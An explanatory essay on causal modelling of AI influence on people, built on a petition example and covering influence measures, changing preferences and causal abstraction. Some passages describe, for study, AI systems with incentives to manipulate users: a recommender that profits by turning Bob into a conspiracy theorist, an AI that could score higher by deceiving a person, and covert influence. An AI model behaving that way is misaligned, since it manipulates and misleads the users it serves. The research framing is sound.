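# Choosing variables and levels of abstraction in causal models of human-AI interaction

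## What does it mean to model an AI's influence on a person causally?

A causal model is a mathematical description of what depends on what in a system, used to work out what would happen if someone changed part of it. Researchers who study the effects of AI systems on people use these models because many of their questions have this form. Would the user have reached a different view if the chatbot had answered differently? Did the recommender change the user's taste, or only identify it? Benthall and Lujan (2026), in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, mention among the uses so far the design of recommenders that do not polarise their users' politics, and attempts to define honesty, deception and manipulation in AI systems.

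There is no standard set of variables for describing a person, so anyone modelling an AI's influence on one must first choose which of the person's states to represent (what they attend to, believe, want and do) and how finely to describe each. A belief, for example, can be represented as a yes or no, a degree of confidence, or several linked convictions. These choices affect what the model shows about the AI's influence, and an influence that appears in one model can be absent from another model of the same events.

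### A reader, a message and a petition

Take a news assistant that answers questions about local politics. A reader asks about a congestion charge that her city is considering, and the assistant sends her one of two messages. Five variables describe what follows:

- M, the message: 0 if it is neutral, 1 if it is one-sided and gives only the case for the charge.
- T, her attention: 1 if she dwells mainly on the benefits of the charge, 0 otherwise.
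- B, her belief: 1 if she thinks that the charge would reduce traffic, 0 otherwise.
- P, her preference: 1 if she wants less traffic enough to put up with a charge, 0 otherwise.
- Y, her action: 1 if she signs a petition for the charge, 0 otherwise.

A structural causal model turns this list into something one can calculate with. The framework in its current form is largely the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, restate his definition: the model consists of a set of variables, a background factor for each of them, an equation for each that gives its value in terms of its background factor and some of the other variables, and a probability distribution over the background factors, which are independent of one another. For the reader, the equations could be

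```
T = f_T(M, U_T)
B = f_B(M, T, U_B)
P = f_P(M, U_P)
Y = f_Y(B, P, U_Y)
```

where each U stands for everything else that bears on the variable in question, such as her commute or what a friend told her last week. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, compare the equality sign to an assignment in a computer program. It works in one direction only. Her belief helps to settle whether she signs, but forcing her to sign would not give her the belief.

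The graph has an arrow into each variable from every variable in its equation: M → T, M → B, M → P, T → B, B → Y and P → Y. Attention, belief and preference are mediators because they lie on paths from the message to the signature. The model assumes that M has no direct effect on Y, so the graph has no arrow from M to Y. A modeller who thinks that a large "sign now" button works on people without changing what they believe or want would add that arrow.

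Endogenous variables are determined by equations in the model, while exogenous variables have values set outside it. Which variables are endogenous affects what kinds of influence the model can describe. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) models an agent who travels to places on a map. The agent's stable preferences and beliefs are exogenous, and its goal and path follow from them. This works for inferring preferences from behaviour, but the model cannot describe how preferences change, because none of its equations determines them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) instead makes the person's preferences and beliefs endogenous, as separate states that evolve over time under the AI's actions.

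An intervention, written do(M = 1), sets a variable from outside the model. It replaces the variable's equation with a constant and leaves all the other equations unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the randomised controlled trial as the practical counterpart, in which a coin flip decides who gets the drug instead of the factors that normally would. The difference between setting a variable and observing it matters when an assistant adapts to its users. Suppose the assistant tends to send the one-sided message to readers who already favour the charge. Readers with M = 1 will then sign more often than others even if the message has no effect. Under do(M = 1) that correlation disappears, because the reader's leanings no longer affect which message she gets.

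If the assistant chooses its messages to pursue an objective, researchers often draw a causal influence diagram, a causal graph in which some nodes represent the AI's decisions and others represent what it tries to maximise. Once the AI's decision rule is fixed, the diagram and its equations become an ordinary structural causal model. Carey and colleagues draw a causal influence diagram for a social media algorithm that maximises clicks. They conclude that the algorithm may have an incentive to change users' opinions, because a path runs from the choice of posts through the user's opinion to the clicks.

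### Measures of influence

An influence measure is a rule that takes a causal model and returns whether, or how strongly, the AI's action affects some human state. Several are in use, and invented numbers make them easier to compare. Suppose that, in a large group of readers, 40% believe the charge works and 50% want its outcome after reading the neutral message, while after the one-sided message the figures are 70% and 60%. Suppose also that belief and preference vary independently, that a reader signs exactly when she has both, and that anyone who would sign after the neutral message would also sign after the one-sided one. Then 20% sign after the neutral message (0.4 × 0.5) and 42% after the one-sided one (0.7 × 0.6).

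The **total effect** is the change in the average outcome when one switches the AI's action from a reference action m′ to another action m, through all routes together:

E[Y | do(m)] − E[Y | do(m′)]

The total effect here is 0.42 − 0.20 = 0.22. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, calls the total effect the easiest causal relationship to interpret, define and estimate. We can measure it by randomising the message, without knowing what happens between the message and the outcome.

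Averages can hide a lot, though. If a message convinces half its readers more firmly and provokes the other half into disbelief, average belief may not move at all. A **divergence** compares the two whole distributions of outcomes. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

Σ Pr(y | do(m)) × log₂ [ Pr(y | do(m)) / Pr(y | do(m′)) ]

with the sum running over all values y of the outcome. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical. For the signatures it comes to about 0.18 bits, and to about 0.16 if the two messages swap places, so even the order of comparison makes a difference. *Quantifying causal influences* (2012) applies the same divergence to the arrows of a graph: cut the arrow, feed the open end with random values drawn from the cause's own distribution, and compare the result with the original. In a model with only M and Y, that gives about 0.04 bits if the assistant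 sends each message half the time, and less and less as it sends the one-sided message more rarely. The strength of an arrow in this sense depends on the assistant's habits as well as on the reader's susceptibility.

The **direct effect** is what remains of the change when one holds every other variable in the model fixed:

E[Y | do(m, t, b, p)] − E[Y | do(m′, t, b, p)]

Pearl illustrates direct effects with discrimination law, where a court asks whether the employer would have acted the same way had only the employee's race or sex been different. In the petition model, the message has no direct effect on signing because it does not appear in the equation for signing. If we remove attention and preference from the model, belief is the only mediator left. With belief held at 1, 60% sign after the one-sided message and 50% after the neutral one, so the direct effect is 0.10. With belief held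 at 0, nobody signs, and the direct effect is 0. (Pearl calls these controlled direct effects. For his natural direct effect, each reader keeps the belief she would have had under the neutral message, which gives 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.04.) If we remove belief as well, the entire effect of 0.22 becomes direct. The readers are the same in all three models, but the direct effect differs because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, "Directness is relative to a variable set".

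A **path-specific effect** is the part of the effect that travels along chosen routes. One cannot isolate it by holding mediators fixed, since the mediators on the chosen route have to move. Pearl's solution is to switch routes on and off. Along the chosen routes the new message takes effect, and everywhere else each equation receives the input it would have had under the reference message. Write B(m) for the belief that a reader would have after message m, P(m) for her preference, and Y(b, p) for what she would do with belief b and preference p. The effect through belief is then

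E[Y(B(m), P(m′))] − E[Y(B(m′), P(m′))]

which is 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.15. The corresponding effect through preference is 0.4 × 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.04. These add up to 0.19 and not to 0.22. The missing 0.03 are readers who sign only because the message changed their belief and their preference together, and no accounting by single routes has a natural place for them. In linear models the problem does not arise.

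Path-specific effects are attractive if one thinks that some ways of influencing people are acceptable and others are not. A designer may be happy for the assistant to inform the reader about traffic but not to influence the reader's preferences. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes training an AI to maximise only the effect of its actions that does not run through such "delicate" states, with users' preferences and political beliefs as its main examples. However, this effect combines a reader's belief after one message with the same reader's preference after the other, and no experiment shows both. Estimating it therefore takes further assumptions, such as the independence of the background factors.

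All four measures so far describe a tendency across many readers, or across the chances facing one. A question about an **actual cause** concerns a particular case: this reader got the one-sided message and signed, and did she sign because of it? The plain idea, which lawyers know as the but-for test, is that the message caused her signature if she would not have signed without it:

M = m and Y = 1 in fact, but Y would have been 0 under do(m′)

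Of every 100 readers who get the one-sided message, 42 sign. Twenty of those would have signed anyway, so the message is a but-for cause of signing for the other 22. The but-for test fails when there is a backup cause, such as a friend who would have persuaded the reader to sign if the message hadn't. Fuller definitions of causation deal with such cases, but they are quite sensitive to the choice of variables.

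### The reference action

Each of these measures compares the AI's action with a baseline, and the choice of baseline can change the result. The example used the neutral message as its baseline. If 30% of readers would sign when the assistant sent nothing, then compared with sending nothing, the one-sided message has a total effect of only 0.12, and the neutral message, which reminds people of the costs, has an effect of −0.10. Ward, Everitt and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, suggest comparing what happens when the AI acts with what happens when it does nothing or takes some safe baseline action. They describe how to measure impact rigorously as an open question.

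Farquhar and colleagues treat the default action as a design choice, and their simulation illustrates why it has to be one. In it, a recommender shows articles to ten types of user, who are assumed to grow more interested in whatever they see. Preferences drifted under every recommender they tried, including one that picked articles at random. The random recommender therefore changes people when compared with users whose preferences stay frozen, but by construction it has no effect when random recommendation is the baseline. Both comparisons make sense, so a modeller who reports only one number should say which comparison it uses.

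### The choice of variables

The formulas include the reference action, as m′, but they assume a finished model and give no method for choosing its variables. According to Halpern and Hitchcock, this choice is partly subjective, but once the modeller has made it, the world determines which equations are correct, and anyone can in principle check them by intervening. A traffic engineer asked for the cause of a serious car accident may name the road design, a sociologist the pub near the highway, and a psychologist the driver's recent break-up. Each can build a model with correct equations that supports their answer. Halpern and Pearl, whose definition of actual cause is the best known in this literature, concede in *Causes and Explanations* (2013) that much depends on choosing the "right" variables and that they have no general theory of how to do so.

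An extreme case in the petition example is a reader who drives to work and does not want the charge regardless of its effect on traffic, so P = 0 under either message. She doubts that the charge would work after the neutral message and believes it would after the one-sided message, but she signs in neither case. In a model with M, B and Y, the total effect of the message on her belief is 1, the largest possible value. In a model with only M and Y, the equation for Y is Y = 0, and the total effect, the divergence and the direct effect are all zero. The smaller model contains no mistake, since it correctly predicts that she will not sign after either message.

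The two models do not conflict, because one is about belief and the other is about signing. But they give different answers to whether the assistant influenced this reader, yes in the first and no in the second, and the formulas above do not settle which model to use. The zero also depends on circumstances that the smaller model leaves out. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a modeller who omits a variable assumes that it stays at a value that makes the equations appropriate. If the reader changes jobs, takes up cycling and comes to want quieter streets, P becomes 1, and she now signs if and only if the assistant sent her the one-sided message. The smaller model's equation then changes from Y = 0 to Y = M, for a reason that model does not include.

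Experimenters make a similar choice when they decide what to ask participants. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) found that AI answers influenced beliefs well beyond what the usual binary measures capture. It therefore added a measure of how far each person moves towards or away from the AI's position, along with separate categories for beliefs that the AI reinforced or weakened without reversing them. The finer measure records the change in a user who already agreed with the AI and became more certain, which a count of reversals would miss.

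## Which states of a person can be variables, and what does each choice leave out?

The coarsest option is a single variable for the whole person. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) use one in a causal influence diagram of a recommender system. At each step, the system chooses posts based on the user's state, receives a reward, and affects the user's later states. The diagram shows that a system maximising its total reward has an incentive to influence the user. It doesn't show whether the posts changed what the user noticed, thought or wanted, because a single node represents all three. Carroll, Chan and colleagues acknowledge that it is often ambiguous which nodes such a diagram should have.

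Modellers who split the node usually end up with some selection of attention, beliefs, preferences and actions.

### Attention

The simplest stand-in for attention is exposure, meaning what the system put on the screen, which platforms can easily record. In the petition example, though, exposure is the same variable as M, so a reader who dwelt on the benefits of the charge and one who skimmed the message would have the same value.

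A second representation is the consideration set, a term from economics and marketing for the options a person weighs before choosing. Suppose the reader would rather write to her councillor than sign a petition, but the assistant mentions only the petition, so writing to the councillor never occurs to her and she signs. The assistant has not changed what she believes about either option or how she would rank them, so a model with only beliefs and preferences cannot represent this influence. A consideration set can, but it records only which options she considers. It would miss a reader who considers both the costs and the benefits of the charge but spends nearly all her time on the benefits, which T is meant to capture.

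A formal model can omit attention even when the paper discusses it. *Constructive Alignment* discusses at some length how tools and interfaces direct attention, and gives the example of a recommender whose short, fast content may shorten people's attention spans. Its formal model has no attention variable, so a shorter attention span would have to appear as a change in preferences or beliefs. The navigation model in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* has no attention variable either. Its agents choose among the places they believe are open, so the only belief that can rule out a café is that it is closed. An agent who never thought of the café would look the same in this model as one who had been wrongly told it was closed.

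### Beliefs

Researchers often represent a belief as a probability, or a probability distribution over the possible states of the world. One advantage is that probabilities can be scored against the facts. The Brier score, for example, is the squared gap between the probability someone gave to an event and what happened (1 if it occurred, 0 if not), so lower is better. Suppose the one-sided message raises a reader's confidence that the charge would reduce traffic from 0.4 to 0.7. Her error falls from 0.36 to 0.09 if the charge does reduce traffic, but rises from 0.16 to 0.49 if it doesn't. Her belief shifts by the same amount in both cases, so a model must also include the state of the world to distinguish informing her from misleading her. *Constructive Alignment* proposes that the expected factual error in the beliefs that feed into a person's preferences should not grow.

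The navigation model uses a cruder description, with one yes-or-no entry for each of 24 places. All the places are open, so the only possible mistake is to think that one is closed. The model can therefore represent an assistant that wrongly convinces people a shop is closed, but not one that sends them to a shop that has shut down.

A list of separate beliefs also leaves out how they are connected. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) uses a psychological model called BENDING, which places beliefs in a network with evidence and perceived norms (what people think others do and expect). In this model, the more central a belief is, the more other beliefs shift when it changes. The message about the charge might leave B unchanged but convince the reader that most of her neighbours support the charge, or that the council would spend the money well. Either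 belief could affect her later views more than the point about traffic, and the petition model includes neither.

Making belief (B) and signing (Y) separate variables, with an arrow from B to Y, also involves a philosophical assumption. The petition model fits better with the view that a belief is a mental state with a content, which helps to cause actions and is distinct from them, than with a dispositional account. On a dispositional account, to believe something is to be disposed to act, reason and speak as if it were true. The arrow would then connect a disposition to the behavior that displays it, and it would be odd to speak of changing the belief without changing any tendency to act.

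### Preferences

A utility function gives every outcome a number, while a ranking gives only the order. If a reader already preferred quiet streets to cheap driving and now prefers them much more strongly, the ranking stays the same. The navigation model uses a third format, a set of probabilities that describe how likely the agent is to want each of six kinds of activity and which places it favours for each.

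All of these can treat a person's preferences as one thing. *Constructive Alignment* divides them into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity (longer-term commitments about who one is) and abstract values. The reader might want to drive tomorrow without paying, aim to get to work by nine, think of herself as a green voter and value fairness to people who can't afford the charge. Modelling the layers separately lets us measure how much they conflict, for instance by comparing how likely she would be to sign if she acted on each one alone. A message that strengthens her green commitments without changing her wish to drive for free increases that conflict. But if her overall preference stays on the same side of the line, P does not change, and a model that represents her preferences only by P shows no influence.

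Asking people about their preferences can help create them, which is a harder problem. *Constructive Alignment* cites the well-known finding that people favour a medical treatment more when it is described by its survival rate than by the equivalent death rate. What people appear to want also depends on whether they choose between the options, rate them or put a price on them. If the assistant ends its message with "Would you accept a small charge for cleaner air?", it may partly produce the preference it records. A variable for what the reader wanted before the question would then represent a preference that didn't yet exist.

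The word "preference" has at least two meanings in this literature, an expressed judgement and a reward function. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) studies reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements help to train an AI system. It examines how to influence the preferences people express, using three models of how those preferences relate to reward, while the task's "ground-truth" reward function stays the same.

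### Fixed or changing preferences

The biggest choice is whether preferences can change within the model. In the petition example, this means choosing whether to include the arrow M → P. Without it, do(M = 1) leaves the reader's preference unchanged, so no influence measure can detect an effect of the message on P. The total effect on P and the divergence are both zero, no path from the message to the signature runs through P, and the message is never the actual cause of a preference.

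A modeller who leaves out a change in what readers want will attribute its effect on signatures to something else. In the example, 20% sign after the neutral message and 42% after the one-sided one. If she sees only the signatures and assumes that half the readers want the outcome whichever message they read, she would infer that belief rose from 40% to 84%, because 0.84 × 0.5 = 0.42. Belief actually rose to 70%. If she also measures belief, her model predicts that only 35% will sign. She may then account for the missing 7 points by adding a direct arrow from the message to the signature, and report that the message made some people sign without changing what they wanted.

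*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what follows if a person's preferences can change. It extends the Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change states, and one reward function that scores every step. The dynamic-reward version adds the person's cognitive state θ, which the AI's actions can change, and gives each θ its own reward function.

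In their main example, an AI can either expose Bob to conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he reverts when the AI stops. His scores for the AI's two actions depend on which Bob is doing the scoring:

| | AI leaves Bob alone | AI shows conspiracies |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

The argument then runs as follows.

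1. The two Bobs disagree about the whole policy. Natural Bob never wants the AI to show him conspiracies, even at times when he would be a conspiracy theorist, and influenced Bob always wants it to. No policy is best by both standards.
2. A model with a single fixed reward function therefore has to use somebody's scores, often without anyone having decided whose. A recommender that learns from clicks uses the scores of whichever Bob is present at each step. Over three steps, showing conspiracies earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, and leaving him alone earns 30. The best policy under this rule is to convert him.
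3. Using only the initial Bob's scores protects him if he starts out natural. But if he was already a conspiracy theorist when the designers learned his preferences, the same rule keeps him one, and pulls him back if he ever drifts away.
4. Using the final Bob's scores makes it best to convert him even when there is only one step.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight such rules and find problems with all of them. Some reward influence that the person may not want, and others are so cautious that they would have the AI do nothing in many settings.

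Their definition of influence compares the probabilities of the possible sequences of cognitive states under the AI's policy with those under inaction. An ordinary Markov decision process is the special case with only one cognitive state θ. Only one sequence is then possible, so its probability is 1 under every policy, including inaction.

Detecting an influence on a person's cognitive state, θ, needs no new formalism, because adding θ to the list of state variables is enough. To judge the influence, one could also keep a single reward function that depends on θ, but Carroll and colleagues argue that this leaves open which θ should score a step that begins in one cognitive state and ends in another. The natural reading is to use the current θ, which is the rule that leads to Bob's conversion.

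Judging it may require information that the model doesn't contain. In another of their examples, Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to work out. She dislikes the nudges while she is tired and wants them once she has energy. The states, actions and scores are identical to Bob's, yet many people who object to converting Bob would be happy for the trainer to nudge Diana.

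The variable θ is also very broad, covering anything that affects how the person evaluates the AI's actions, including beliefs and emotions. If the one-sided message affects both B and P, a model with only θ combines the 0.15 through belief, the 0.04 through preference and the 0.03 that requires both into a single effect of 0.22. Carroll and colleagues agree that it seems strange to call a change of belief a change of reward, but they doubt that anyone can fully separate the two in practice. Separating them would also raise the question of whether to score the AI by the person's actual beliefs or by what she would believe if she had the facts right. An AI scored by her actual beliefs could score higher by deceiving her.

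Later work accepts the case against fixed preferences but disagrees about what should replace them. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends that case from individuals to societies, whose values change through cultural drift, new generations and sudden shifts in conditions. It criticises assistants that target a user's currently inferred preferences. But it also describes the problem as AI systems earning rewards for acting against users' "true" preferences, and Carroll and colleagues question whether a person has a single true reward function.

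### Separating the world, beliefs and preferences

*Constructive Alignment* objects that the dynamic-reward model has no layers of preference, and that its most cautious rule would often recommend inaction. It treats influence as unavoidable and tries to limit it. To do so it splits θ, so that the world, the person's beliefs and her layered preferences are three separate states:

```
Pr(next world, preferences, beliefs |
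   current world, preferences, beliefs, AI's action, interaction structure)
```

The interaction structure is how the system presents information, frames options and asks for input. The AI's trained policy chooses the action, while designers and institutions set the interaction structure. In the petition example, M = 1 might combine one-sided arguments with a page layout that puts the "sign" button first. If readers come to want the charge more, we can use a model with both variables to separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of the layout. The division is less clear for a chatbot that writes its own text, because its choice of words is both an action and a way of presenting information.

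The paper measures influence on preferences as the distance between the average preference state under the AI's policy and the average under a baseline. It caps both the shift at each step and the total over time. Because the measure uses averages, opposite shifts cancel. If every reader's support for the charge starts at 0.5, and the message moves half of them to 0.9 and half to 0.1, the average is still 0.5 and the measured influence is zero. Carroll and colleagues' definition compares whole distributions, so it would register this change.

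Where nobody can observe the preferences, *Constructive Alignment* suggests comparing the actions they would lead to in a fixed situation. This raises another form of the last section's problem. A reader who comes to want less traffic but still thinks the charge wouldn't work doesn't sign in either case, so the comparison doesn't detect the change in preference.

The formula gives one joint rule for the next state and doesn't specify which arrows run between beliefs and preferences. The paper leaves those arrows to richer models, although in earlier research by the same authors, correcting students' mistaken ideas about education changed what they wanted from it. The petition model rules out such an effect because it has no B → P arrow.

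The navigation model in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* does commit to particular arrows:

```
preferences → type of activity → destination ← beliefs
destination → path
```

An agent first draws a type of activity from its preferences, then picks a place of that type from those it believes are open. An agent that wrongly believes one café is closed therefore tends to go to another café, while one whose preferences change may go to a park. Because preferences and beliefs are separate, one can intervene on either alone. Replacing an agent's inferred preferences in the trained system shifted the predicted destinations towards places that fitted the new preferences. Marking a place as closed in the agent's beliefs lowered the predicted chance of a visit, though "in a complex way".

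The model has no AI in it. Someone who adds an assistant has to decide whether its messages affect beliefs, preferences or both, and with an arrow only to beliefs, no message can ever change what the agent wants. There is no arrow from beliefs to preferences either, so an agent that thinks its favourite café has closed for good will never lose its taste for coffee. (The researchers could check the inferred states because they had simulated the agents. Whether one can infer them from real behaviour is a separate problem.)

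### How the person came to the belief

Two people can hold the same belief with the same confidence but differ in how they got it. Guingrich and colleagues use the term "belief offloading" for cases in which people rely on an AI system to form or maintain their beliefs for them. They set three conditions: the person adopts the belief because of what the AI told her, she then reasons or acts on it, and it continues to guide her in line with the AI's original output after the conversation ends.

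Their example is a newcomer to Cambridge who asks a chatbot where to buy groceries. The chatbot suggests Waitrose, an upmarket chain. He starts shopping there regularly and over time comes to see himself as part of a "posh" crowd that he never meant to join. On his own, he might have chosen ALDI, which is cheaper. They contrast this with asking for a nearby shop with good prices and quality products. In that case he is looking up information, which is ordinary cognitive offloading, like storing a password on a computer.

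A list of what people believe would have the same entry, "Waitrose is the place to shop", for this newcomer and for a neighbour who had compared all the shops in town. The three conditions improve on such a list because the first is about what caused the belief. But they don't quite separate forming a belief from taking one over. If the assistant gives the petition reader good arguments, and she checks them and is convinced, she too believes because of the message, acts on the belief and keeps it.

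One way to tell the cases apart is to ask what would have happened if the assistant had stated its conclusion without arguments. Someone who took the belief over from the assistant would probably have adopted it anyway, while someone who formed it by weighing the arguments would not. We can't answer that question with a model in which M is only "neutral" or "one-sided", because M has no value for a bare conclusion. Such a model leaves out detail about the AI's action as well as about the person.

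### Modelling actions only

Representing a person only by her actions would avoid all of these difficulties. Signatures, purchases and clicks are on record and can be counted without a theory of belief. This approach also avoids relying on what people say about their mental states. Carroll and colleagues, writing about manipulation, note that people may be wrong about how a system affects them, and that asking whether it changed their behaviour may itself prompt them to say yes. Models of behaviour alone can also predict well. In the navigation study, the system that had to base its predictions on explicit beliefs and preferences did about as well as a comparable one that had learned to infer the same states but was not required to base its predictions on them.

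Two influences can produce the same action but affect the person differently. Suppose one reader signs because the assistant gave her an accurate traffic forecast, and another because it gave her a false one. Neither would have signed after the neutral message. In a model with only M and Y, the two cases are identical.

When the true figures come out, the second reader may withdraw her signature and the first won't. An actions-only model can capture this difference by including later actions, but only once the withdrawal has happened. To predict it beforehand, the modeller has to know what the second reader would do if her belief changed, and a record of signatures alone doesn't contain that.

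Some differences may also matter even if no later action reveals them. Carroll and colleagues describe covertness, the degree to which a person is unaware of how an AI system is trying to change her, as one way to distinguish manipulation from persuasion. Someone who doesn't know about an influence can't consent to it and may fail to resist it. A modeller forecasting how many signatures the petition will get can ignore covertness, but one who wants to know whether the assistant manipulated its readers needs a variable for what they knew about its aims. None of the petition models so far includes this variable.

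## When does a coarse causal model stand in correctly for a finer one?

Every model of the reader leaves things out, and the theory of causal abstraction offers a way to tell which omissions matter more. It compares two causal models of the same system, a fine model and a coarse model with fewer variables or fewer values. The coarse model stands in correctly for the fine one if it gives the right results for interventions, at its own level of detail. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) gives the example of human behaviour, which we can study as neurons firing or as beliefs, desires and intentions. The same definitions apply to any two levels, so they are useful even though nobody has a neuron-level model of someone reading about a congestion charge. For example, we can use them to compare a model with two kinds of trust to a model with only one.

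### Two kinds of trust

Suppose the reader uses the news assistant to check claims about the charge, and her accuracy, A, is the percentage of claims she judges correctly. Her trust in the assistant has two parts, each 0 or 1. Calibrated trust, C, is 1 if she accepts what the assistant tells her when it gives good evidence. Uncritical trust, D, is 1 if she accepts what it tells her without evidence. A survey with a single question about how much she trusts the assistant might record the sum, Trust = C + D.

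Checking whether Trust can replace C and D takes three steps.

1. Choose an **abstraction map**, a function that turns each state of the fine model into a state of the coarse one. Here the map adds C and D and leaves A alone, so (C = 1, D = 0, A = 70) becomes (Trust = 1, A = 70).
2. Match the interventions. Both do(C = 1, D = 0) and do(C = 0, D = 1) correspond to do(Trust = 1), because each makes the sum 1. The intervention do(C = 1) has no counterpart in the coarse model, because it leaves D free and the sum could be 1 or 2.
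3. Check the **consistency condition**. In the words of Schooltink and Zennaro (2024), in *Aligning Graphical and Functional Causal Abstractions*, intervening and then abstracting must give the same result as abstracting and then intervening.

Whether the condition holds depends on how trust affects accuracy. The table gives two invented possibilities.

| Fine intervention | Trust | A = 60 + 10C + 10D | A = 60 + 20C − 20D |
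|---|---|---|---|
| C = 0, D = 0 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| C = 1, D = 0 | 1 | 70 | 80 |
| C = 0, D = 1 | 1 | 70 | 40 |
| C = 1, D = 1 | 2 | 80 | 60 |

With the first equation, the coarse model A = 60 + 10 × Trust passes. If we set C = 1 and D = 0 in the fine model, accuracy is 70, and coarsening that state gives Trust = 1 and A = 70. If we coarsen the intervention first, we get do(Trust = 1), and the coarse equation also gives A = 70. The two results also match in the other three rows.

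With the second equation, do(Trust = 1) gives A = 80 if the reader's trust is calibrated and A = 40 if it is uncritical. A coarse model has only one value of A for Trust = 1, so it must be wrong about at least one of these cases. Changing its equation can't fix this, because the variable Trust doesn't distinguish the two kinds of trust. do(Trust = 1) is an **ambiguous intervention**, meaning that it can be carried out in several ways with different effects.

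The first equation might describe an assistant whose claims are mostly true whether or not it gives evidence for them. The second might describe an assistant whose claims are mostly false when it gives no evidence for them. So total trust can be a sound variable for one assistant but not for another, even with the same readers.

### Total cholesterol

Total cholesterol is a real case of the same kind from medicine. It combines two forms of cholesterol that a poor diet affects: LDL, which raises the risk of heart disease, and HDL, which is believed to lower it. Spirtes and Scheines discussed the resulting ambiguity in 2004, and Xia and Bareinboim (2024), in *Neural Causal Abstractions*, built a small model inspired by their work. In this model each form is either high (1) or low (0), and total cholesterol is their sum. The probability of heart disease is 0.9 if LDL is high and HDL is low,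 and 0.1 otherwise. Setting total cholesterol to 1 therefore gives a probability of 0.9 if LDL is the high form and 0.1 if HDL is. Xia and Bareinboim add that real studies of total cholesterol often conflict, as one would expect if the diets in different studies changed different forms.

The difference between LDL and HDL does work in the cholesterol model, because the two cases it merges, both low and both high, have the same risk of 0.1. A difference also works for the second trust equation, A = 60 + 20 × (C − D), since A depends only on C − D. A modeller may therefore be able to fix an ambiguous variable by combining the same components differently, without adding detail.

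Xia and Bareinboim call the general requirement the **abstract invariance condition**. If two fine states have the same coarse description, every equation in the fine model must map them to results that also share a coarse description, whatever the values of the background factors. They prove that a fully consistent coarse model exists only if this condition is met by the fine model or by another model that yields the same answer to every causal question.

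The requirement that a coarse variable work in every equation is demanding. Suppose we add a second outcome, the number of times a week the reader consults the assistant, equal to 2 + C + D. Neither the sum nor the difference of C and D is sound for both outcomes, because consultations depend on the sum and accuracy depends on the difference. If we keep both, we can work out C and D from them, so we are back at the fine model. Someone who adds an outcome to a study may therefore need to redefine mental states that worked for the old one.

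### From exact transformations to constructive abstraction

In the trust example, it was fairly obvious which interventions in the coarse model correspond to which in the finer one. The formal definitions differ mainly in how freely they let the modeller choose this correspondence, and the earliest is too permissive.

Rubenstein and colleagues introduced the **exact transformation** in 2017. The modeller supplies two causal models with probabilities, a list of allowed interventions for each, an abstraction map τ, and a separate function ω that matches every allowed fine intervention i with a coarse one. The coarse model is an exact transformation of the fine model if, for every allowed i,

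```
τ [ distribution of fine states under do(i) ]
      = distribution of coarse states under do(ω(i))
```

Every allowed coarse intervention must also match at least one fine intervention. If one fine intervention sets everything that another sets and more, the same must be true of the coarse interventions they match.

Beckers and Halpern illustrate the definition with a referendum. The fine model has 99 voters and two advertisements that may influence them. The coarse model has the vote totals of three groups, such as young single people, and records who won. If the only allowed interventions are to run or withhold the advertisements, the coarse model is an exact transformation of the fine one. If we also allow interventions that change one person's vote, it is unclear what their coarse counterparts would be, because fixing one vote does not fix the group's total. A claim that a coarse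 model is correct must therefore specify which interventions are allowed.

The condition applies only under the chosen probabilities, so it can hold between unrelated models. Suppose a model of the petition reader and a model of the tides each have background factors that are certain to take one set of values, and neither model allows interventions. Each model then has only one possible outcome, and a map that sends every state of the reader to the one possible state of the tides satisfies the definition. To exclude such cases, Beckers and Halpern define a **uniform transformation**, which must work for every probability distribution over the fine model's background factors.

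Even this allows a causal relation in the fine model to disappear from the coarse one. Here is one of Beckers and Halpern's examples in terms of the petition:

- In the fine model, the reader signs exactly when she believes that the charge works, so Y = B. The allowed interventions are do(B = 0) and do(B = 1).
- The coarse model has the same two variables but no arrow between them, so each depends only on its own background factor. The allowed interventions are do(B = 0, Y = 0) and do(B = 1, Y = 1).

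Suppose the abstraction map leaves every state unchanged and matches do(B = 1) in the fine model with do(B = 1, Y = 1) in the coarse one. Both interventions produce a reader who believes and signs. The corresponding interventions with zeros also match, so the coarse model is a uniform transformation of the fine one, even though belief causes signing only in the fine model. The test does not detect this difference because the coarse intervention directly sets the signature that belief would have caused.

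Beckers and Halpern solve this by deriving the matching of interventions from the abstraction map. They coarsen all the fine states compatible with a fine intervention. If the result is exactly the set of coarse states compatible with some coarse intervention, the two interventions match. Otherwise the fine intervention has no counterpart, which is why do(C = 1) had none. In the petition example, the map changes nothing, so do(B = 1) can only match do(B = 1). The coarse model then fails because it leaves the signature to chance under do(B = 1).

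A **τ-abstraction** uses this derived matching and adds two requirements. First, every coarse state must correspond to at least one fine state, which excludes "coarse" models with possibilities that the fine model lacks. Second, there must be a map from the fine model's background factors to the coarse model's that reaches every value of the coarse factors and makes the two routes agree for every allowed intervention and every value of the fine factors. The definition doesn't require probabilities.

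Some τ-abstractions still have coarse variables that no one can set separately. Beckers and Halpern describe a grid of black and white pixels, with coarse variables for the number of black pixels in the upper half and the number in the left half. Because the halves overlap, some pairs of totals are impossible, and no intervention on the pixels can set one total without restricting the other. Psychological scores can have the same problem. If a trust score and a satisfaction score share a question, a reader with the highest possible trust score cannot have the lowest possible satisfaction score. A **strong τ-abstraction** excludes such cases by requiring that every intervention on the coarse variables have a counterpart in the fine model.

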